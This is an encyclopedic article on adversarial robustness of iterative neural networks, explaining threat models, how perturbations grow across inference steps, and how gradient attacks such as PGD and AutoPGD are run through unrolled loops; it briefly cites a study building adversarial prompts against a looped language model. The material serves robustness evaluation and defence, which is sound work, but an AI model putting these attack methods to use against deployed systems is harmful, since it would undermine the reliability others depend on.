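# Adversarial robustness of recurrent and iterative neural networks across inference steps

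## Networks that take several inference steps, and what it means to attack them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its input to make it fail. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. For example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a wallet, and the classifier's label changes to "beaver". The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

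Most classifiers pass an input through a stack of layers once. Others run the same computation on one input several times, updating an internal state on each pass, before producing a final answer. Each pass is an inference step. An answer can be read from such a network after any step, so anyone who attacks it or measures its robustness has to specify which step's answer they mean.

### Budgets, goals and access

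An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are 1/255 apart when the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that, yet they changed a network's label for an image with a perturbation about the size of the smallest bit. They explained that small changes can add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, raises it by εmn. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8/255 can move such a sum by about 4,700 times the average weight.

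The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a specified norm, which is a rule for measuring size. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to eight levels at once. On a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, a perturbation that uses all of this allowance has an L2 norm of about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,069 unchanged.

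Attackers also differ in their goals and their access to the network. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) set out the usual scheme in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack, which is harder, must make it output a class the attacker chose in advance. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture, weights and gradients, and knows how any defence works. A score-based attacker can submit inputs and see the output probabilities, while a decision-based attacker sees only the final label. A transfer attacker doesn't need to query the network, because they build the adversarial example on a substitute model and rely on different models tending to make the same mistakes.

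### The same input, several passes

Most of the networks at issue fit one formula, with z(t) for the internal state after t inference steps and x for the input:

z(t+1) = f(z(t), x), with an output y(t) = g(z(t)) available at every step.

The function f has the same weights at every step, and g turns the state into class scores. An attack replaces the input x with x + δ, and δ stays the same for the whole run. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, a 2026 paper, separates "autonomous" networks, where the update depends only on the state, from "recall" networks, where it also depends on the input. The perturbation enters an autonomous network once, through the starting state, but enters a recall network again at every step.

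Five families recur in the literature.

- Predictive coding networks add feedback connections with which each layer tries to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, and use the reconstruction errors to correct the layers step by step.
- Sequential attention models take several glances at one image, with a recurrent controller choosing what to weight at each glance.
- Equilibrium networks look for a state z* that a further step would leave unchanged, so that z* = f(z*, x). (Their solvers often take cleverer steps than plain repetition, so the formula above is an idealisation for them.)
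- Neural differential equations let the state change continuously, and a numerical solver cuts that change into steps.
- Looped transformers send the state through one block of layers again and again; a block of L layers used R times has an effective depth of L × R, as *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) puts it.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked such a network in the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. Their target was a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that classifies handwritten digits through an iterative inference procedure. Its error rate rose from 0.88% on clean digits to 97.5% under attack at ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation budget, though the digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them. The attack needed no special adaptation because the inference procedure was differentiable from end to end.

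A recurrent network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, poses a different problem because each step brings new input for the attacker to change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, unrolled the network to remove its cycles, computed how each word affected the output, and swapped words until a film-review classifier changed its classification. About nine swaps per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, raised the error rate on the training set to 100%. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, computed guaranteed lower bounds on the perturbation an attacker needs when each frame (element of the sequence) can vary within its own ball of radius ε. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, proved that robustness to changes in many frames implies robustness to a change in one, and that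 the converse is false. A recall network with a fixed image resembles a sequence network that receives the same frame at every step and whose attacker must change every frame identically, so a guarantee against changes to one frame would not cover it.

### Counting steps

Three different counts tend to be called "steps" or "iterations". The network takes inference steps. The attacker takes attack steps, each an update of the perturbation by the attacker's optimiser, and makes queries, each a call to the network that returns an output.

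In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) varied both the number of inference steps, from 2 to 16, and the number of attack steps, from 10 to 1,000, in one experiment. Each step of a gradient attack runs the network forward through all its inference steps and then works back through them. A 1,000-step attack on their 16-step model therefore takes 16,000 inference steps per image in the forward direction alone. They also tried an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs on pairs of randomly perturbed images. It used 100 attack steps, with 4,096 random directions per step and two queries per direction. That is roughly 819,000 queries per image, so the number of attack steps alone doesn't show how much computation the attack takes.

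A second source of confusion is that studies vary the number of steps in different ways. *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) took one trained predictive coding network, froze its weights and read its output at successive inference steps. At step 0 the network is identical by construction to the ordinary classifier it was built from, so any later change in robustness comes from the repeated computation. Zoran and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each step count. When their 16-step model beats their 2-step model, the cause may be the extra steps at inference, but it may also be that training with more steps produced different weights, including in the underlying image-processing network. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and a plot with "number of steps" on the horizontal axis does not show which one was made.

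An earlier predictive coding paper reported accuracy that rose from about 60% at step 0 to more than 70% at step 6. Choksi and colleagues found that the seven accuracy figures came from seven different networks, each scored only at the step it was trained for, which had misled readers into seeing one network gradually improve its guess. When Choksi and colleagues measured a single network's accuracy at every step, it performed at chance in the early steps and became accurate only in the last few.

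Even with the same weights, running a model for four steps can give a different answer from reading its fourth-step answer during an eight-step run. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that in some architectures the chosen number of steps also determines the computation within each step. Running a model for more steps than it was trained for can also worsen its predictions, which researchers call overthinking. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), the prediction loss of a plain looped language model with 191 million parameters rose by 0.454 when it ran for eight steps, beyond its trained count, compared with 0.060 for the paper's modified design. Both increases occurred without an attack, so if robust accuracy falls at high step counts, the first check is whether clean accuracy falls there too.

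### Success rate and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within the budget. For untargeted attacks the two are nearly mirror images. Dong and colleagues compute robust accuracy over all N test inputs, and untargeted success over only the M inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. So long as the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one,

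robust accuracy = (M / N) × (1 − untargeted success rate).

A network with 80% clean accuracy that faces a 50% untargeted success rate has a robust accuracy of 40%.

Under targeted attacks, accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an input can end up in a class that is neither the true one nor the target. The last column gives the share of such inputs for the 16-step model of Zoran and colleagues under targeted gradient attacks at an L∞ budget of 16/255.

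| Attack steps | Still correct | Reached the target class | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 57.45% | 9.33% | 33.22% |
| 100 | 44.19% | 38.83% | 16.98% |
| 250 | 40.71% | 44.82% | 14.47% |
| 1,000 | 38.70% | 48.16% | 13.14% |

Between the weakest and the strongest attack, targeted success rises by 39 points while accuracy falls by only 19. The model misclassified 27% of the images before any attack, and the share classified as neither the correct class nor the target ends up well below that. Presumably the longer attacks move many already misclassified images to the target class, which raises targeted success without lowering accuracy.

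A low targeted success rate is weak evidence that a network classifies well under attack. Zoran and colleagues had a reason to prefer targeted attacks, because their test set, ImageNet, has so many near-identical classes that an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake one dog breed for another. But a version of their model that they trained against stronger attacks kept 46.65% accuracy under 250 steps of targeted attack and only 9.8% under 200 steps of untargeted attack with the same perturbation budget.

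A network's accuracy on clean images can change from one inference step to the next. One of the networks in *Predify* fell from 77.29% at step 0 to 75.35% at step 15. For their attack experiments, Choksi and colleagues therefore kept only 1,000 images that each network classified correctly at every step, and gave each image the same target class throughout. This makes attack success rates comparable across steps, but the selected images are probably easier than average.

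### Attacked step and readout step

The attacked step is the inference step whose output the attacker optimises against, and the readout step is the one whose output the evaluator scores. These can be different steps, and a robustness figure is hard to interpret unless both are known. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, tested equilibrium networks with a standard gradient attack that took its gradients at the final state. In every configuration they trained, some intermediate state was more robust than the final one. Early states may really be less distorted, and the paper proposes early readout as a defence partly for that reason, but the attack had also never targeted those states. Yang and colleagues treated the gap as a symptom of masked gradients, meaning gradients too poor to guide an attack, and built new attacks that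 use the intermediate states.

Multi-exit networks, which are ordinary layered networks with extra classifiers attached part of the way up, show most clearly how much measured robust accuracy can depend on which output is attacked. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained one with seven exits to withstand attacks on its last exit. Each input leaves at the first exit that is confident enough. Robust accuracy was 42.74% under an attack on the last exit but 5.58% under an attack on the second, with the same weights and the same budget of 8/255, because attacked images could leave through exits that the training had not protected. Hu and colleagues then attacked each exit separately and all of them jointly in two ways, and reported the lowest of the nine results. Successive exits have different weights, unlike successive inference steps, so the size of this gap may not carry over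 to iterative networks, but the reason for checking attacks on different outputs still applies.

Measured robustness also depends on how attacks are scored. *NEO-KD* (2023), another study of multi-exit networks, counts certain attacks as successful only if they mislead every exit, so a perturbation that fools six exits out of seven is a failure. Under the rule in *Triple Wins*, the same perturbation succeeds whenever the input leaves through one of those six. When the stopping step depends on the input, the attacker can influence the readout step too. *A Panda?* (2020) describes attacks that push the early exits towards uniform, low-confidence outputs, so that the network keeps computing.

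A complete threat model for an iterative network specifies the attacked step and the readout step, as well as the norm, the budget, the goal and the attacker's access. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) specifies both steps explicitly. It builds adversarial prompts against a looped language model running with one, two, three and four loops, then tests each set of prompts at all four depths. The results form a four-by-four grid in which the attack and test depths match on the diagonal, and the other twelve cells measure how well an attack built for one depth works at another.

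## How a small input change grows or shrinks from step to step

A perturbation that makes a network answer incorrectly at its second inference step may have no effect on its answer at the eighth, because the difference it makes to the internal state can grow, shrink or change direction at each step. For small perturbations, a short formula describes how this difference develops.

### The sensitivity recursion

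In a network with the update z(t+1) = f(z(t), x), let J(t) be the matrix of derivatives of the state z(t) with respect to the input x. A small input change δ moves the state at step t by about J(t)δ. The input reaches the next state by two paths, through the current state and directly, so the chain rule gives

J(t+1) = (∂f/∂z) J(t) + ∂f/∂x,

where both derivatives are those at the current state and input. The first term takes the change that has already built up in the state and passes it through the network once more, which may stretch, shrink or rotate it. The second term is the fresh effect of reading the altered input again. If the starting state doesn't depend on the input, J(0) is zero, and every difference between the clean run and the attacked run originates in the second term.

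Over t steps, J(t) is a sum with one term for each time the network read the input. If the state settles at an equilibrium where all eigenvalues of ∂f/∂z are below 1 in magnitude, *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* proves that the sum converges to (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x. This is the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a), and it becomes large when an eigenvalue is close to 1. Eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude guarantee only that a disturbance eventually decays. It can grow first, which matters if the answer is read early. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, but it turns a disturbance of (0, 1) into (10, 0.5) in a single step.

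Derivatives describe only very small changes, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) bounds the gap between the clean and attacked states for a perturbation of any size. The bound has the same two parts, labelled "Perturbation from x" and "Accumulation in z".

An autonomous network, which carries a state forward without reading the input again, has no second term, so its sensitivity is the product of the step derivatives. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which this product separates nearby states. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) notes that this exponent can't exceed the long-run average of the logarithm of the step derivative's norm, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The actual growth may be much smaller than this bound,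 since successive steps can stretch in different directions.

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, used a product of this kind to argue that neural differential equations resist attack. If the rate of change of the state has Lipschitz constant K (the most by which a function can multiply the distance between two points), then n solver steps of length h multiply an initial change by at most (1 + hK)ⁿ. Over a fixed time T = nh, this bound never exceeds e^(KT). With K = 2 and T = 1, it is 6.2 for ten steps, 7.2 for a hundred and 7.4 in the limit, because extra steps divide the same period more finely instead of extending it. But an upper bound on growth doesn't show that growth is small, and one of their own experiments is evidence against relying on it. Shrinking h in ordinary residual networks lowers the bound if K stays fixed, yet it gave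 them no obvious robustness. Presumably training compensated by increasing the rate of change, and K with it.

### How far an equilibrium can move

Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L in the state and M in the input, and that L is below 1, which makes f contractive in z. Write d(t) for the distance between the clean and the attacked state. Each step shrinks the old gap by at least the factor L and adds at most M‖δ‖:

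d(t+1) ≤ L d(t) + M‖δ‖, so d(t) ≤ M‖δ‖ (1 − Lᵗ) / (1 − L).

As t grows, the right-hand side approaches M‖δ‖ / (1 − L), which is the furthest the equilibrium can move. This is twice the one-step bound when L = 0.5, ten times when L = 0.9 and a hundred times when L = 0.99. The bound is smallest after one step and grows with every later step. Contraction keeps the effect of the input change finite, but the argument does not show that the effect shrinks as the network runs longer.

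In *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks*, Wu Fung and Berkels (2024) proved a bound of the same form for changes to a network's parameters instead of its input. They note that designers can enforce contraction with spectral normalisation, which rescales a weight matrix to limit how much it can stretch any vector. For a layer σ(Wz + Ux + b) whose activation σ never increases distances, L is the norm of W and M is the norm of U.

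Contraction in this sense is a stricter condition than necessary. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) replaces L in the denominator with a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which never exceeds L and can be negative. It uses the resulting bound to certify that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label. For example, the equation z = −2z + x has L = 2, and plain repetition makes the state diverge. Its one-sided constant is −2, which gives a bound of 1/(1 + 2), and the equilibrium x/3 does move by exactly a third of any input change. A damped solver, which goes only part of the way at each step, still reaches this equilibrium. An equilibrium can therefore have low sensitivity to the input even when plain repetition doesn't converge to it.

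### Disturbing the state and changing the input

A network that settles into an attractor, a state that draws nearby states towards it, can still be vulnerable to attack because a change to the input can move the attractor. In the one-dimensional network z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + x, if the state is raised by 1 once and the input stays the same, only 0.12 of that increase remains after 20 steps. If the input is raised by 1 instead, the network reads the altered input at every step. After 20 steps the state is 8.8 above its clean value, and the difference is approaching 10, even though the pull towards the attractor is equally strong in both cases.

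Yang, Li and colleagues observed this in an equilibrium network trained on adversarial examples. The solver's remaining error had a similar distribution for clean and attacked images, so the attacked runs converged about as well, but to wrong answers. The network's state always starts at zero, so the difference can only come from the input. The attacked runs tended to end with flatter class probabilities, though. For one image plotted step by step, prediction entropy fell on the clean version and stayed high on the attacked one.

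*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* proves that, for almost all parameter settings, an autonomous network has only isolated equilibria, whose positions don't depend on the input. The input only determines which equilibrium the state reaches. In the long run, a small perturbation therefore either makes no difference or sends the state to a different equilibrium. Near a stable equilibrium, the gradient of the state with respect to the input also decays exponentially to zero.

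This decay is one source of masked gradients. For example, suppose an autonomous network starts at z(0) = x, updates by z(t+1) = 0.9z(t), and assigns the class by the sign of z. At x = 0.2, the gradient of z with respect to x is about 0.00003 after 100 steps, but lowering x by slightly more than 0.2 still flips the class, as it does at step 1.

The same distinction affects how to interpret noise experiments. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, found that models that re-read the prompt tolerated far more random noise than models that carry it forward. But the noise was added to a random starting state in the first group and to the embedded prompt in the second.

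### A worked example in two dimensions

The following network is small enough to solve by hand. Its state has two coordinates, starts at zero and follows

z(t+1) = Az(t) + x, with A = diag(0.9, 0),

and its class is the sign of z₁ + z₂. The first coordinate keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, while the second keeps nothing. After one step the state equals x. After two it is (1.9x₁, x₂), after three (2.71x₁, x₂), and in the limit (10x₁, x₂). At every step the network is thus a linear classifier, with the weights w in the table below. The smallest L2 change that brings an input to the decision boundary is its distance from that boundary, |w·x| / ‖w‖, and anything beyond it flips the class.

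| Readout step | Weights w | Smallest change for x = (1, 0.2) | Smallest change for x = (0.2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | (1.9, 1) | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 3 | (2.71, 1) | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Limit | (10, 1) | 1.01 | 0.30 |

Both inputs are equally robust at first. More steps make the first input somewhat harder to attack and the second much easier, although the weights and the rule are the same for both. This happens because repetition rotates the decision boundary from the diagonal line x₂ = −x₁ at step 1 to the nearly vertical line x₂ = −10x₁ in the limit. The rotation brings the boundary closer to the second input, (0.2, 1), which lies near the vertical axis.

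We could not have predicted this from the size of the gradient alone, because the norm of w grows about sevenfold, from 1.41 to 10.05, for both inputs. The score alone is not enough either. For (0.2, 1), z₁ + z₂ rises from 1.2 to 3, which looks like growing confidence, but the distance to the boundary falls by almost two-thirds. The distance is the score divided by the sensitivity (the norm of w), so it depends on both.

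Averages over a test set can hide the effect entirely. If the inputs were spread evenly over all directions, a given perturbation budget would flip the same share of predictions at every step, because turning the boundary only changes which inputs lie near it. Iteration would appear to increase robustness on a test set made up mostly of inputs like (1, 0.2) and to reduce it on one made up mostly of inputs like (0.2, 1).

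An attack built for one step of this network may fail at another step or be larger than necessary there. For x = (0.2, 1), the smallest attack on the limit changes the input by about (−0.30, −0.03), but at step 1 the attacked input still scores 0.87 and keeps its class. The smallest attack on step 1, about (−0.6, −0.6), also works at the limit but is nearly three times as large as necessary. For x = (1, 0.2), the smallest attack on either one fails on the other.

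### The attacker as a controller

Control theory studies how to steer a system by choosing its inputs over time. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated an attack in these terms: the recurrent network is the system, the perturbation is the control signal, and the attacker wants to steer the state into a region with a different label. They approximated the network in continuous time and wrote e for the gap between the attacked and the clean state:

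de/dt = A e + B δ.

This is the continuous version of the sensitivity recursion, where A is the effect of the state on itself and B is the effect of the input. It holds for perturbations of any size because A and B are averages of the derivatives between the clean and attacked values.

From this equation they derived an upper bound on the gap in which the sensitivity to the state appears in an exponent, while the sensitivity to the input is only a multiplier. They concluded that the weights between state units matter more for robustness than the input weights. They also showed that the gap keeps widening after the attacker stops if the matrix measure of −A is negative. This measure is related to the matrix norm but can be negative, and it also underlies the one-sided constant of Jafarpour and colleagues. In a network whose activations stay between −1 and 1, two trajectories can't separate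 at a steady rate forever, so the condition can hold only for a while or in part of the state space. A wide gap produces a wrong label only if it points across the decision boundary.

Deka and colleagues built a greedy attack that uses only the current input and state, changing the input at each moment in the direction that most reduces confidence in the right class. They compared it with a perturbation that an optimal-control solver planned over the whole sequence. In the example they show from a toy task of sorting sine waves by period, both fooled the network, and the two signals changed sign at about the same moments. On a network that receives handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time, perturbations of this type lowered accuracy from 96% to 61% at a size of 0.05 per pixel, and to 13% at 0.2. Targeted attacks on a classifier of motion-sensor data changed "standing" to "sitting" every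 time but never "laying" to "walking", so some target regions are evidently much harder to reach than others.

An attacker who alters a single image can't adjust the control signal in this way, because they must choose one constant signal before the first inference step. These success rates therefore don't carry over to recall networks with a fixed input.

### How extra steps can help or harm

An iterative network may remove errors by pulling its state towards the kind of states it learned from data. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, measured such a pull in looped transformers that compute Rule 30, a chaotic rule for updating a row of black and white cells, at one update per inference step. In six designs whose state decays, for example because the network multiplies it by 0.9 at each step, small errors halved within six steps. In three designs without decay, they took at least 32.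 After a larger disturbance that flipped cells, 52–94% of the damaged runs in the decaying designs went back to applying the rule correctly, compared with at most 10% in the others. However, these recovered runs applied the rule to the wrong row and never returned to the right one. The pull therefore offers no protection once an attacker has moved the state to a valid state that belongs to a different input.

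Extra steps may also widen the margin between the top answer and the others. In six of the eight looped language models that Olszowiec and colleagues examined, the margin between the two most likely tokens kept growing after the top token had stopped changing. This helps against an attacker only if the margin grows faster than the sensitivity, and in the worked example it did not for (0.2, 1).

Averaging is a third possibility, and it works better against noise than against an attacker. In the network z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + x, fresh random noise with standard deviation 1 at every step gives the state a standard deviation of about 2.3, because much of the noise cancels out. A constant input change of 1 does not cancel out and shifts the state by 10. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a form of averaging to a looped language model by moving the state only part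 of the way towards each loop's output. With this change, noise injected into every loop's output raised the prediction loss by 0.61 instead of 2.86, though the noise was not optimised to cause errors.

Distortion can accumulate from loop to loop. If each loop can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 1.5, an ordinary looped model can amplify a change to its starting state by at most about 26 times after eight loops and about 430,000 times after 32. With the partial updates of Li and colleagues, the corresponding limits are 3.3 and 6.5 times. These are upper bounds, and real perturbations may stay far below them.

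A model can also get worse when it runs for more steps than it was trained on, which is called overthinking. In the same study, the ordinary looped model was trained with eight loops, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from about 11 at eight loops to 58 at 32, with no attacker involved. With partial updates, perplexity still rose, but only from about 11 to 18. Adding the input back at every step didn't prevent the problem either. Kavuncu and Hafez tried this on a model without decay, trained on up to 12 steps, and it stopped being reliable somewhere between steps 19 and 25.

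## Gradient-based targeted attacks through the steps

In the two-dimensional example, the network was a linear classifier at every readout step, so a formula gave the smallest attack at each one. No such formula exists for a trained image classifier, so the attacker has to search, usually by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest. The search repeats one short update many times. The update is the same for an iterative network, but the gradient takes more computation and is often less useful.

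### The basic update

The attacker picks a target class c and a loss that falls as the network's output moves towards c. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, where p_c is the probability the network gives to c.

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero, or to a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network on x + δ up to the attacked step and compute the loss from the output there.
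3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
4. Move δ a distance α against the gradient.
5. Project δ back into the ε-ball (the set of perturbations within the budget) and clip the image to valid colour values.
6. Go back to 2 until the attack steps run out.

With an L∞ budget, attack step k is

δ(k+1) = clip(δ(k) − α · sign(∇ℓ), −ε, ε),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The sign keeps only the direction for each colour value, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α before clipping. With an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its own length, and shrinks any δ longer than ε to length ε. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) writes both as one rule: take a step in the steepest direction that has unit length in the chosen norm, then project. Either way the overall size of the gradient drops out, so a gradient that is merely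 small does no harm.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced this update as the basic iterative method. The attack started from the clean image and changed each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each attack step. In the targeted version, the target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that more than 99% of the resulting images were misclassified, counting any wrong class rather than only the target.

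The choice of target affects the result. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class for each image and the hardest. An iterative network's least likely class can change from one inference step to the next, so a fair comparison between steps requires the attacker to use the same target at each one.

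### Step size, restarts and the number of attack steps

Kurakin and colleagues used min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) attack steps, with ε counted in levels. This gives 10 attack steps at a budget of 8 and 20 at a budget of 16, slightly more than a value needs to reach the edge of the ball. This can be far too few for a strong attack. Against the attention model of Zoran and colleagues, targeted success was about five times as high after 1,000 attack steps as after 10.

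*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) with a random starting point the standard attack. To test the effect of the starting point, the researchers restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at nearly orthogonal perturbations, but their final losses were tightly clustered. One run was therefore almost as good as many for those networks, which process an image in a single pass. This may not hold for an iterative network, but the test is easy to repeat on a few images. If the final losses vary widely, a single run is unreliable.

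More attack steps help only if the step size suits them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few attack steps, so a large step count says little about an attack's strength. Their alternative, AutoPGD, chooses the step size η as it goes. Written for a targeted loss, with d(k) for the sign of the gradient and Π for the projection, its update is

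u = Π(δ(k) − η d(k)),
δ(k+1) = Π(δ(k) + 0.75 (u − δ(k)) + 0.25 (δ(k) − δ(k−1))).

The last term is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. The step size η starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. With 100 attack steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check improved the loss, or if η was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best perturbation so far. The user sets only the number of attack steps.

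AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 defended models. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, where the PGD variant with a constant step of 2ε worked best. Very large steps are therefore also worth trying when attacking a network with a long loop. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) drew the step size at random, which gave better results than classical PGD on two small image datasets without extra computation.

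### Which loss to follow

Carlini and Wagner posed the problem differently. They looked for the smallest perturbation that reaches the target, by minimising

‖δ‖² + λ · max( max over i ≠ c of y_i − y_c , −κ ),

where y_i is the network's score for class i before conversion to probabilities (its logit). The second part is the margin by which the best rival class leads the target. It stops falling once the target leads by κ, so the attacker gains nothing from further confidence and can spend the effort on making δ smaller. The attacker searches for a suitable weight λ, and writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which keeps colour values valid whatever w is. One run gives a distance for each image, from which a whole budget curve follows. With attacks of this kind Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks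 from 95% to 0.5%.

The margin can also replace cross-entropy inside PGD. Croce and Hein compared these two losses and their own, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides a margin by the spread between high-ranking logits. These are average robust accuracies over the 43 models under untargeted attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
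| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| AutoPGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss gained four to five points, while a better step-size rule gained one or two. Cross-entropy does worse because its gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. If the probability of the true class rounds to 1, the untargeted gradient rounds to zero, even though the decision boundary may be close. Croce and Hein showed this by dividing all the logits of a published defence by a constant, which changed no predictions but made PGD much more effective.

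This matters for step curves because a classifier's margin can keep growing from step to step, as it did in most of the looped language models of Olszowiec and colleagues. An untargeted cross-entropy attack can then weaken at later steps simply because the logits are larger. A targeted attack largely avoids this problem. As long as p_c is near zero and the true class dominates, the gradient of −log p_c is approximately the gradient of the true class's logit minus that of the target's, with neither scaled down. The code has to compute the loss from the logits, because a probability rounded to zero has no usable logarithm. The scale of the logits doesn't affect DLR, whether the attack is targeted or untargeted.

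### Backpropagation through every inference step

To get the gradient at inference step T, the attacker unrolls the loop, which means treating its T passes as T layers of one deep network that share their weights. Backpropagation then runs through them in reverse. Write a(T) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the final state. For earlier steps,

a(t) = (∂f/∂z)ᵀ a(t+1),

and if the starting state doesn't depend on the input, the gradient with respect to the input is

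∇ℓ = sum over t from 0 to T−1 of (∂f/∂x)ᵀ a(t+1).

Backpropagation through the steps computes the sensitivity recursion in reverse order. Each step that takes in the input adds one term to the gradient, and the term from an early step is backpropagated through almost all the steps.

Standard backpropagation stores the activations of every inference step, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. In a 16-step loop, the attacker can store only every fourth state and recompute the rest, which roughly halves the memory but adds about one more forward run. Time is harder to save because every restart repeats all the forward runs, and the backward passes at least double the work.

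Repeated multiplication can also shrink a(t) until the attack has no usable gradient. For example, an autonomous network might start at z(0) = x, update by z(t+1) = tanh(3z(t)) and assign the class by the sign of z. From x = 0.2, the state rises to about 0.995 in four steps and stays there. The gradient of z with respect to x is 2.1 after one step, about 10⁻¹² after ten and below 10⁻⁵⁷ after forty. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient after forty steps to zero, so no signed or normalised update can move δ. Yet lowering x by slightly more than 0.2 flips the class at every step, including step 40, and an attacker who optimises against step 1 finds that change at once.

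Recall networks, which receive the input again at every step, are less prone to vanishing gradients because the most recent copy of the input reaches the output without passing through further steps of the loop. If the same network starts at zero and follows z(t+1) = tanh(3z(t) + x), its gradient at x = 0.2 settles near 0.007, which is large enough for an attack step that uses only the gradient's sign.

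Exploding gradients also make the effect of an attack step hard to predict. Suppose each of 32 loops multiplies small differences by 1.5, for a total factor of about 430,000. The gradient then predicts that an input change of 1/255 moves the state by nearly 1,700. If the state can only range from −1 to 1, this prediction holds only for far smaller changes, so the gradient is correct at the current point but gives almost no information about where the next attack step will land.

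### Choosing the attacked step

Attacks computed on the iterative network itself all optimize a weighted sum of the losses at the different inference steps. The end-to-end attack puts all the weight on the last step. Putting it all on the first step takes only as much compute as attacking an ordinary classifier, but the attacker has to hope that the perturbation still works at later steps. The attacker can also put the weight on an intermediate step or spread it over all steps. Another option is to compute perturbations on a static copy, the same classifier without its iterative part, and transfer them to the full network.

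If only the final answer counts, a perfect search would make the end-to-end attack at least as strong as any other, because all the attacks choose perturbations from the same ε-ball. When an attack on the first output fools the final answer more often, the end-to-end search has failed. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, usually saw this in CNN-F, a classifier with feedback connections. They gave two reasons: the unrolled network is several times deeper, and some of its activation functions switch abruptly, so the attacker has to approximate their gradients. When they used an attack that estimates gradients from outputs alone, targeting the last output worked better in most of their configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This suggests that the end-to-end attack was weaker because of its backpropagated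 gradients, not its objective.

The first-output attack can also fail, as the two-dimensional example showed, because a perturbation that is ideal at step 1 may do nothing later if the decision boundary turns between steps. Attacking an intermediate step, as Yang and colleagues did with equilibrium networks, is a compromise between attacking an early step, where the boundary may be in the wrong place, and attacking the final step, where the gradient may be too poor to follow.

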